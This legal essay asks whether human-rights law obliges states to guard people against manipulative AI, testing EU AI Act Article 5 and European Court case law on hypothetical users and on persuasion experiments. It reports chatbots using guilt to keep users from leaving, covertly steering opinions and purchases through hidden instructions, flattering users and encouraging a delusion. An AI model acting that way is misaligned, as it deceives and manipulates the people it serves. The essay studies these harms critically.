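The man will struggle to prove that the chatbot's plea changed what he did, because he cannot compare the same evenings with and without it. In *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, Teo (2024) argues that he should not have to, because courts should treat manipulation as an objective concept that does not depend on its effects on individuals. Otherwise, Teo argues, the right to freedom of thought would have little practical meaning once AI systems can shape the choices of many people at once. A judge who accepted this would examine the chatbot more than the man, looking at what triggers the plea, what instructions the model received and what the company measured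 when it chose the wording.

Kokkinakis gives this view some unexpected support. Greek law punished attempts to intrude on a person's beliefs, whether or not they succeeded, and in that case the target's only evidence was that the attempt had failed. The judges did not object to the law covering failed attempts.

An objective test still has to specify which techniques are wrong, which is harder to do without pointing to effects. Harutyunyan and Yeremyan, in *Freedom of thought*, would treat manipulation as unlawful when it is large-scale and intensive, uses big-data tools such as AI, and aims, out of self-interest, to steer people's decisions towards a particular outcome. The pleading chatbot fits this description, but so does nearly every well-funded online advertising campaign. Cheong (2024), who wants to revive freedom of thought as a protection against manipulative AI, concedes that eliminating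 such manipulation entirely is unrealistic. If so, a test that ignores effects needs another way to exclude trivial cases. Seriousness and duration, as Keese and Leiser use them, could help.

The objective approach is more useful to a legislator or regulator than to the man. A regulator can act against a design before anyone complains, but judges at the European Court of Human Rights would still ask how the state's failure had affected him.

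### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains a binding test for prohibited manipulation. Point (a) prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take one they would not otherwise have taken. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission published guidelines on these terms in February 2025, but they do not bind courts.

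The technique is the easiest element to establish in the chatbot's case. The man reads the plea, so it is not subliminal, but one of the Act's recitals also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. The guidelines do not require that anyone intended to manipulate, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training. The plea may also be deceptive if the chatbot does not find the nights hard.

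The guidelines explain "material distortion" by drawing on EU consumer law, where the term comes from. The test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision that they would not have taken otherwise. A regulator could apply this test using the company's own trials. Suppose that 2 per cent of users who received a plain "good night" bought the upgrade, against 6 per cent of those who received the plea. The plea would have changed some decisions, even though nobody could tell whose. The AI Act is awkwardly drafted on this point. It covers practices with either the objective or the effect of distortion, which suggests that a failed attempt is enough, but it also requires a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.

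The man's case will probably fail the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and judge it by its severity, scale and duration. Paying €15 a month and losing some sleep is unlikely to be enough. The guidelines do include a similar example, a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and could lead to suicidal behaviour. They also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, and treat it as lawful because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. That chatbot could be impermissible under Shaheed's factors, since the smokers never agreed to the technique and could not detect it.

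Point (b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It again requires material distortion and significant harm, but it requires no particular technique and does not mention informed decisions. It would cover a chatbot that exploits a fourteen-year-old's inexperience. It protects the lonely man less. Under the guidelines, loneliness is not a specific social situation because anyone may experience it, though a regulator may take it into account under point (a).

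*Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025), an article on the Act's treatment of manipulation, criticises the ban for imprecise definitions and regulatory gaps, and calls for mandatory transparency and continuous independent oversight. The criticism of imprecise definitions is fair for "purposefully manipulative", which the Act never defines. For the chatbot, though, the bigger obstacle is the harm requirement, which is clear enough.

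The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban in points (a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), these new bans are due to take effect on 2 December 2026. The new points use the word "manipulates", but to mean altering pictures and recordings.

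The new bans nevertheless show another way to write a rule about manipulation, because they do not require proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm in each case. A company that sells a system not intended for such material still breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Under a similar rule for companion chatbots, an inspector could say goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times, count how often it pleads with the user to stay, and ask what the company had done to prevent this.

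### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Must the influence be hidden? | Must the person be in a weak position? | What must be shown about effects? | The pleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkinakis and Larissis | No | Rank was decisive for the airmen | Nothing, if the means were improper | Probably not improper, since he can leave |
| Shaheed | No, but it counts | No, but it counts | Harm is one factor, and its role is disputed | Probably manipulation |
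| Keese and Leiser | The influence or its source | Yes, or an imbalance of information or power | A broad effect on mental autonomy, judged from the other answers | Probably below the threshold |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | Distorted decisions and likely significant harm | Banned only if the harm is significant |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | Yes, through age, disability or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Not for a lonely adult, possibly for a child |

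Some of these elements are much easier to prove than others. The company's logs would show what triggered the plea and how often the man received it. Its design documents would show whether anyone considered a label or an off switch, and its sales trials would show the plea's effect across all users. A court that can order the company to disclose these records could decide on concealment, frequency and average effect without determining what anyone was thinking. Deciding whether the man's consent was truly informed, or his mental autonomy "globally" affected, is closer to judging his whole life, and two experts could reach opposite answers in good faith.

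Significant harm lies somewhere in between. Medical and bank records can prove it, but usually only after it has happened. The words "reasonably likely" let a regulator act earlier if it has good evidence from other users.

By contrast, a copy of the system prompt would quickly prove that the instruction about basic income was hidden. The voter also has a strong case under Shaheed's factors, because she did not know about the steering and could not switch it off. Keese and Leiser's test might also help her, if a judge accepts that forming a political opinion is linked with a core aspect of external autonomy. But a one-point shift in her view of a welfare policy is hard to describe as significant harm, so a state that relied only on Article 5 of the AI Act would probably leave her unprotected.

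## Showing that AI persuasion is a serious enough risk

A claimant must also convince a judge that the danger was real enough that the state should have acted. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. These experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change opinions in one conversation. It is much less clear whether such changes happen in ordinary use, last, or amount to manipulation.

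### What one conversation does to opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, they were 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than a control group. Among people who initially opposed that position, the difference was 15.2 points.

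Hause Lin and colleagues studied opinions of candidates instead of policies in a *Nature* paper the same year. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about six minutes of chat moved Americans nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and some Trump supporters came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. That shift is smaller, probably because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, but it is still larger than campaign video advertisements usually produce. In a direct comparison with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Researchers disagree about whether conversation matters. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message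 from the same model, but Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring added much to one generic message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not make the debaters significantly better. These results weaken a government lawyer's argument that people have always lived with one-sided influence from other people.

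Most of this effect fades. When the same team retested participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. Surveys that only ask which side people are on may also miss some effects, since people can lose confidence in a view without changing sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations that left people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views failed.

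### Paid participants and ordinary users

All these people had agreed to discuss politics in exchange for payment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a person must receive a message before she can accept it. A survey experiment guarantees that participants see the message, but people may never see it in ordinary life.

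Velez and colleagues tested both steps in the basic income experiment. Their chatbot found an opening to mention basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. This rarity explains only part of the weak result, because participants who received the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, against 0.36 for one open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

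The government would add that few people ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

The claimant has a good answer in a smaller test from the same project. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, it had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their attitudes moved 0.168 standard deviations compared with those of people who got a balanced account, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income. A hidden slant seems to work much better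 when the user is already discussing the subject, so the voter's case is stronger if she asked the assistant about welfare policy herself.

Nobody knows whether the main effect lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey after finding such a small first effect. Eight weeks is also too short to show what years with the same assistant would do.

Stated opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, mostly because people who already sympathised went on to act. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. Neither a claimant nor a government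 can therefore rely on the size of a shift in opinion to prove whether behaviour changed. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and none of these experiments recorded actual votes.

### Hidden advertising and pleading companions

Covert steering was far more effective in a shopping experiment. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked American readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide the promotion, the figure fell to 40.7 per cent, and people could rarely identify the promoted books.

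Even when people were warned in advance and the books were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. That should worry a government that wants to rely on disclosure rules. But the steered shoppers were as likely as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, and only about one in twenty changed their minds after learning of the steering. The stakes were also tiny, and each person shopped only once.

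The man whose companion chatbot begs him to stay can cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In controlled chats with American adults, replies that used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment, which helps his argument that the plea bypasses judgment. But the participants were members of the general public in a test chat, not lonely people six months into a relationship with an app. The same replies also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so companies have some commercial reason to avoid them.

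Ethics would limit any experiment on people who really are vulnerable. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers cannot defensibly inflict real harm on participants. They instead measured small stand-ins for harm, such as whether people would give up part of a bonus to try a fictitious food supplement. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires likely "significant harm", which an ethical experiment will not produce directly, so a regulator will always have to infer it.

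| Experiment | People | Comparison | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political chats | 76,977 | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month, for one model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI against experts | 6,923 | Non-political chat, and human persuaders | AI 12.9 points, humans 7.3 (people surveyed again later) | AI 1.9 points, humans 0.4, after 5–10 months |
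| Velez and colleagues: covert argument | 3,160 across all groups | Same chatbot without the instruction | 1 point after eight weeks | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues: open argument | As above | Chat about autumn | 21 points | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: petitions | 14,779 | Non-political chat | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing | Not measured |
| Salvi and colleagues: sponsored books | 2,012 | Search engine | 61.2% against 22.4%; 40.7% if concealed | One session only |
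| De Freitas and colleagues: goodbyes | 3,300 | Chats without the tactics | Up to 14 times more activity after goodbye | One session only |
| Akbulut and colleagues: manipulation test | 10,101 | Printed-style information cards | Strongest on finance, weakest on health | One session only |

### Persuading with facts

The explanation for these effects is a problem for the claimant, because the AI seems to persuade largely by giving people many checkable claims. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. The most persuasive was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points in people's views. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. In the contest with the debaters,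 the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

A chatbot that wins people over by giving them many reasons is persuading them, because it appeals to their judgment. The European Court of Human Rights protected Mr Kokkinakis's right to try to convince his neighbour, and it is hard to see why being good at it should make the attempt improper. Using personal data might. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports a debate study with 900 people in which GPT-4 was 81 per cent more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* lists the details it received, such as age, sex, job and political affiliation. The 2025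 experiments were far larger and tested tailoring in several ways, so a court should probably give them more weight.

The claimant's first reply is that many of the AI's factual claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent otherwise. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, six or seven of them wrong. In the 2026 contest, listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

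That is a serious worry, but it does not show that the falsehoods caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A judge could still decide that someone who cannot check 22 claims in nine minutes has not really exercised her judgment on them, although the same is true of anyone listening to a barrister who talks quickly.

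Her next, stronger reply is that facts drove changes of opinion but not of behaviour. In the petition study, the fact-heavy strategy won the fewest signatures, adding 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques, including emotional appeals, anticipated regret and gradually larger requests, added 23.7. The defence that a chatbot merely informs people is therefore weaker when the complaint is about something they did, such as signing, paying or staying online.

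Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulation from persuasion. People in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a hidden goal. The researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency with one group, and not to deceive another group. In the policy chats, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies to the first group and 8.8 per cent of replies to the second. Yet the two groups often changed their beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

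The government can argue that manipulation adds little, so the law need not address it. The claimant can reply that a model told not to deceive still used manipulative techniques in about one reply in eleven, and that these techniques are wrong whether or not they work. Her answer fits Teo's argument that courts should judge the technique, not its effect on each person. It helps her define the wrong, but not show that the risk is serious.

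The bookshop is her best evidence on both points. The chatbot there succeeded mainly by running down the unsponsored books, either adding caveats or describing them flatly. Shoppers cannot weigh enthusiasm that the chatbot withheld from those books the way they can weigh a good argument for another. The evidence on politics supports her less, since the large effects there came from open argument.

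### Evidence from products on the market

Audits and users' accounts add to the experimental evidence by showing what products already on sale do. De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play users saying goodbye 1,200 times to six popular companion apps, and in 37 per cent of cases the app answered with guilt, a teasing hint or another emotional hook. Because the users were simulated, the audit is good evidence of how the apps behave but not of how people react. In three sets of real chats, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations included a farewell, so the apps have plenty of opportunities to use these tactics.

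Evidence that users come to harm is weaker. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) records people who became dependent on their AI companions for comfort and advice, including one who felt sad to be "venting to an AI". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects users' own stories, including 11 instances of emotional pressure from human-like chatbots or apps. In one, a user who was deleting an account saw a message that appealed to "the love that we shared". People who write about addiction are not a random sample of users, and loneliness may have led them to the app rather than the app making them lonely.

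One randomised trial favours the companies that make AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the 21-day trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

A trial of that size could easily miss a rare but serious harm. Suppose a companion app seriously harms one user in a thousand. The chance that a group of 183 includes even one such person is about one in six, and her results would barely change the average. Among ten million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 people. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* makes this argument about both social media and AI. It adds that the companies hold the detailed records that could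 settle the question, and that they withhold this data while citing the lack of published proof in court.

The remaining evidence concerns mechanisms and single cases. The Centre cites tests in which AI models endorsed users' feelings and judgments about 45 per cent more often than humans did, a tendency known as sycophancy. These tests measure only what models write, so they don't show how it affects users. The Centre also cites a case report of a woman with no psychiatric history who came to believe that she was talking to her dead brother through a chatbot, which had repeatedly encouraged the idea. Her case shows that a severe outcome can follow heavy use, but not how often it does or whether she would have fallen ill anyway.

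Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports are good evidence that people are trying to persuade voters with AI, but they don't establish whether it works.

### Whether the risk is foreseeable, serious and traceable

Foreseeability is the easiest point for a claimant to establish. The United Kingdom would struggle to deny that it knew what AI persuasion can do, because staff of its AI Security Institute co-wrote three of the studies above. Other European governments took part in the 2019 declaration on manipulative algorithms, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* brought the newer findings to general readers. Such evidence shows knowledge of a general danger, which supports a regulatory duty but not an operational one.

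How serious the risk is depends on who complains. For the voter, the measured shift is 1 point, with a margin of error running from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 in the intended one. If a quarter of the electorate used the chatbot, the whole vote would shift by about a quarter of a point, which matters only in a very close contest. The European Court remarked in Bradshaw v United Kingdom that such influence is hard to measure. For the shopper, the effect is large and well measured, but the purchase is trivial. The same technique applied to loans or medicines would be more serious. The teenager's case has the weakest statistics and the gravest harm. It is still the strongest of the three, because a judge can find a danger serious without finding that it is common.

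Harm to a particular person is hardest to prove when the influence has a small effect on many people. In the bookshop study, about 41 in 100 people chose a sponsored book when the steering was concealed, against 22 in 100 with the search engine. If the steering deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it caused roughly 45 per cent of those choices. A shopper who had to prove that the steering more likely than not changed her choice would therefore narrowly lose in court. Without the concealment, the share is 63 per cent and she would win. Concealing the steering reduced its effect, which made it harder to prove that it had changed any one person's choice.

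The voter is in a far worse position. If 40 in 100 users end up opposing basic income and 39 would have opposed it anyway, there is a one in 40 chance that the hidden line changed a given opponent's mind.

Records of what one person saw can be better evidence of harm to that person than averages. The Centre for Future Generations cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, which found that material she saw online was harming her when she died from self-harm. Platforms had shown her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months. An inquest does not decide who is liable, but this one reached a conclusion about a particular child. Families suing over companion chatbots likewise rely on chat logs. The man with the pleading chatbot could use his own logs in a similar way. If the company switched the plea off for a few weeks,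 perhaps to test another wording, his logs would show whether he went to bed earlier.

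## Meeting the European Court's tests for a duty to protect

Proof of a danger is not enough to put a state in breach of the Convention. The European Court also asks what the authorities knew, what they failed to do, whether acting would have helped, and whether they could reasonably have been expected to act. In *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the legal scholar Stoyanova groups these questions under knowledge, causation and reasonableness, and finds that the Court often does not keep them separate.

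The state's knowledge is easier to prove for the regulatory duty than for the operational one. The regulatory duty applies all the time, and the state need only have known, or been able to know, about a general problem of which the applicant's case is an example.

### Gaps in the law

In X and Y v. the Netherlands, a girl was abused by a relative of the head of her care home. Dutch prosecutors could bring the relevant charge only if the victim herself complained. She had just turned sixteen, her disability prevented her from complaining, and the law did not accept her father's complaint instead. The Dutch government argued that she could sue for damages, but the judges held that damages were not enough for a wrong this grave, which called for the deterrent of criminal law. According to CRIN's *X and Y v the Netherlands*, the country later amended its criminal code so that a legal representative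 could complain for such a victim.

The European Court of Human Rights' *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) arose from an advertisement that someone placed on a dating site in March 1999 in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It linked to his picture and claimed that he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. The boy found out when a man emailed him. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had placed the advertisement, and the Finnish courts found that no law let them compel it to do so. The police could get such data only for certain offences, and calumny, the offence in this case, was not one of them.

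Finland argued that calumny was already a crime, that the boy could have claimed damages from the provider and that the internet was only beginning to spread at the time. The judges unanimously found a breach of Article 8. They reasoned that criminalising an act deters little if nobody can identify the offender, and that damages from a third party did not make up for this. Users' confidentiality and freedom of expression also deserved protection, but lawmakers had to provide a framework for reconciling them with the boy's safety. Finland's new law came into force in 2004, too late to help him.

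The voter whose AI system had a hidden instruction about basic income could be in a similar position. Suppose she suspects the steering and asks a court to make the company disclose its system prompt, but the court refuses because the law protects trade secrets without exception. As in K.U. v. Finland, a confidentiality rule would then stop her from establishing who did what to her. But the act in K.U. was already a crime, and it exposed a child to sexual abuse. If the voter's country has no rule against hidden political instructions, she must first persuade the European Court that it needed one, and the Court leaves states much more choice when the wrong is less serious.

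The Court also looks at whether European states are converging on a standard. In K.U., a survey showed that most states already required providers to hand over the data at issue. The voter has a partial equivalent in the EU's ban on some manipulative AI, which applies in 27 of the Convention's 46 states but covers only manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm.

### Dangerous activities and diffuse risks

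The European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned the right to life. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. An expert report had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. The judges found that Turkey had let the tip open and operate without a coherent system of supervision, and that officials had neither told the residents about the risk nor installed gas-extraction equipment that the state could have afforded. The authorities had tolerated the settlement and taxed its residents, though Turkey argued that they had settled there illegally.

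The judges in Öneryıldız held that the duty to regulate covers any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk. A companion app that keeps suicidal teenagers talking and discourages them from seeking help might qualify. Turkey's failures suggest that a lawyer should check whether anyone inspects such apps, whether companies must report deaths and near misses, and whether anyone warns parents. The voter can't use Öneryıldız directly, because the line about basic income doesn't threaten anyone's life.

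Anyone arguing that states must protect people's thinking from manipulative AI needs a case about a risk spread thinly over a whole population. The nearest is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Walder Wyss' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz* (2024) reports that the judges held by sixteen votes to one that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change. According to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024), the state's main duty is to adopt regulations capable of mitigating those effects and to apply them in practice.

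Switzerland had climate laws but lost *KlimaSeniorinnen* because it had not quantified its national limits on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed earlier targets. Bähr (2025), a lawyer on the applicants' side, reads the judgment as requiring immediate action and intermediate goals on the way to net-zero emissions. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, Switzerland can still choose which specific measures to take.

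A state may therefore breach the Convention even if no one can trace the harm to one official or one day. The voter's government would be in a position a little like Switzerland's if it had announced a policy on AI manipulation but had no regulator able to inspect system prompts, no estimate of how many assistants carry undisclosed instructions and no date for acting.

The government has strong replies. The judges could measure Switzerland against decades of climate science and treaties it had signed, and they stressed that climate change needed its own approach. No comparable body of agreed science or numerical targets exists for AI persuasion. Climate damage is also partly irreversible, whereas the covert argument about basic income had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Judge Eicke, who dissented, thought the majority had created a new right even for climate change. The women's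 case is therefore more useful for arguing that states need a proper framework against a harm the judges already accept as serious than for persuading them that a harm is serious.

### A person the authorities know to be in danger

The test for the operational duty comes from Osman v. the United Kingdom (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil and took the boy's surname, and the family suffered repeated vandalism. In 1988 he shot the boy and his father, and the father died. The judges held that when state authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual", they must take the steps within their powers that could reasonably be expected to avoid it. The family lost its right-to-life claim because the judges found no decisive stage at which the police should have recognised such a risk.

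Diffuse influence rarely meets this test. The voter is one of millions, no official knows that the line exists, and her life is not in danger. The company can identify the man whose companion chatbot begs him to stay, but the state cannot, and the harm to him is lost sleep and €15 a month.

A child in crisis is different. Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy talks to a companion app every night, and his mother emails his chats to the local youth welfare office. In them he writes that he plans to end his life, and the app tells him that nobody else understands him. The office now knows who he is and that he may kill himself. If it files the email and does nothing for two weeks, and he dies, his mother has a serious case under the right to life. The office should have seen him, arranged crisis care, and asked any regulator with the necessary power to make the company step in.

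The duty in that case would be the same if a classmate, not the app, had encouraged him, because it protects the boy's life and not his thinking. The app's manipulation would matter if it showed that the danger was growing, or if the office wanted to act against the company but no law allowed it. In the second case, the mother could also complain of a regulatory failure.

It is unclear how close the danger must be. Stoyanova notes that in Öneryıldız the judges treated the explosion as an immediate risk for years before it happened. In Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal (2019), by contrast, they found no breach of the duty to protect a voluntary psychiatric hospital patient who took his own life 26 days after an earlier attempt, partly because he had shown no worrying signs in the days just before. In Kurt v. Austria (2021) they applied the requirement of immediacy more flexibly to domestic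 violence and expected the authorities to assess the risk. A lawyer for the boy's mother would make the untested argument that a chatbot available every night is more like a violent partner at home than a single threat.

### Believers and speakers under attack

The Court has also required states to protect freedom of thought and expression from interference by private people. In Members of the Gldani Congregation v. Georgia (2007), a group led by a defrocked Orthodox priest attacked a meeting of Jehovah's Witnesses in Tbilisi, beat them and burned their literature. The police were slow to help, and the investigation produced no results. The Court found that Georgia had breached Article 9 because its authorities had not taken the steps needed to let the congregation practise its religion.

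In 2007, an ultranationalist shot and killed Hrant Dink, a newspaper editor who wrote about Armenian identity. The security forces had learned of a plot to kill him and did not protect him. In Dink v. Turkey (2010), the European Court found a breach of the right to life and of Article 10, which requires the state to create a favourable environment for public debate in which people can express their ideas without fear. Turkish courts had helped make Dink a target by convicting him of insulting Turkish identity.

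Both judgments depended on violence that the authorities knew about. The victims already held their views and wanted to practise or publish them, and the attackers were trying to silence them, not to change their minds secretly. The voter needs protection earlier, while she is still working out what she thinks.

An applicant could argue that debate is not favourable to everyone if a company secretly tilts what millions of people hear about a policy. The phrase "favourable environment" is wide enough to allow this argument. But nobody is stopping her from speaking, and the company can claim to be a speaker too. The two judgments offer little guidance on what a state must do about influence that involves no threats.

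### What the authorities should have known

Judges must infer what a state knew from laws, reports, letters and permits, because a state doesn't know things in the way a person does. In O'Keeffe v. Ireland (2014), for instance, they concluded that Ireland had known in the 1970s that adults were abusing children, partly because it had been prosecuting such crimes at a significant rate. A state can also be held responsible if it ought to have known. Stoyanova identifies three ways to read this standard, and the Court has not clearly chosen between them.

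Judges can assess a state's knowledge of a risk by what science had established at the time, in which case the persuasion experiments would count against a government today. They can instead ask what officials would have learned had they done their job, such as by inspecting popular assistants. Or they can consider only the evidence officials actually had, which is easiest for the state. A regulator that never inspects system prompts will have no evidence of the hidden line, so under this last reading the state could benefit from not looking. Stoyanova warns against letting a state excuse itself this way, but adds that the second reading assumes officials had a duty to investigate, which is often what the parties are arguing about.

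Whichever reading they use, the judges should avoid hindsight, so a claimant complaining about events in 2024 can't rely on an experiment published in 2026.

A claimant normally has to prove what the state knew, but the Court shifts some of this burden when only the state holds the evidence. In Öneryıldız it noted that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to explain a disaster. This shift helps less with AI, because the company holds the logs and the state may know as little as the claimant. She would do better to argue that the state's failure to give anyone access to the logs is a gap in the law, like the one in K.U.

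### Whether acting would have helped

National courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. A voter with a one in 40 chance that the hidden line changed her mind would lose on that test. The European Court expressly rejected the test in E. and Others v. the United Kingdom (2002), in which social workers had failed to monitor a man already convicted of abusing children in the same family. It held that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

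Under this test, the court looks at the measure the voter says the state should have taken, rather than at her mind, so she should choose that measure carefully. In the bookshop experiment, most shoppers still chose a sponsored book even when they had been warned and the books were labelled. A government could cite that result to argue that a labelling rule would have had no real prospect of helping. The lonely man should therefore ask for a rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye, rather than a notice that they may do so. The voter should ask for a ban on undisclosed political instructions, backed by inspections.

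The test is generous but has limits. In L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom (1998), a woman with leukaemia blamed her father's exposure to radiation during nuclear tests and complained that the state had not warned her parents or monitored her health. She lost because the judges could not tell whether monitoring would have led to an earlier diagnosis or made her illness less severe. A man who blames a chatbot for a depression that may have had other causes would face the same difficulty.

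Stoyanova also shows that the judges describe the required link differently from case to case, as a "direct causal link", a "sufficient nexus" or a "significant influence", and she doubts that the differences mean much. Sometimes they hardly require a link at all. In Kotilainen and Others v. Finland (2020), the police had decided not to take a gun from a man who then used it in a school shooting. The judges accepted that the police could not have foreseen the shooting and that their decision was not causally relevant to it. They still found a breach, because firearms carry such a high risk that the police should have been especially careful. Treating chatbots like guns would be a bold step for a court, but a claimant could argue that products designed to form attachments with children also call for special care.

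### How much a state can be asked to do

The Court does not interpret positive obligations in a way that would impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, so even a useful measure may not be required. In K.U. it applied the same limit to the legislator. A state could not check every conversation its residents have with chatbots, and trying to would breach their privacy. Stoyanova notes that duties to protect can push a state into a more intrusive role than anyone wants. A disclosure rule enforced by a few inspectors is a far smaller burden.

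Children and other vulnerable people can expect more protection. In K.U. the judges wrote that they are entitled to effective deterrence against grave interference with their private lives. Stoyanova argues that the more control a state has over a situation, the more closely judges will connect it with the harm and the more they will demand of it. In O'Keeffe, a teacher had abused a pupil at a school that the state neither owned nor managed. The judges still held Ireland responsible, because education is an important public service and pupils have little choice but to attend.

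A ministry that puts an AI tutor in every classroom would be in a weaker position than one whose pupils download a companion app at home. If the tutor started to encourage emotional dependence, the ministry could not easily call this a private matter between the child and the company.

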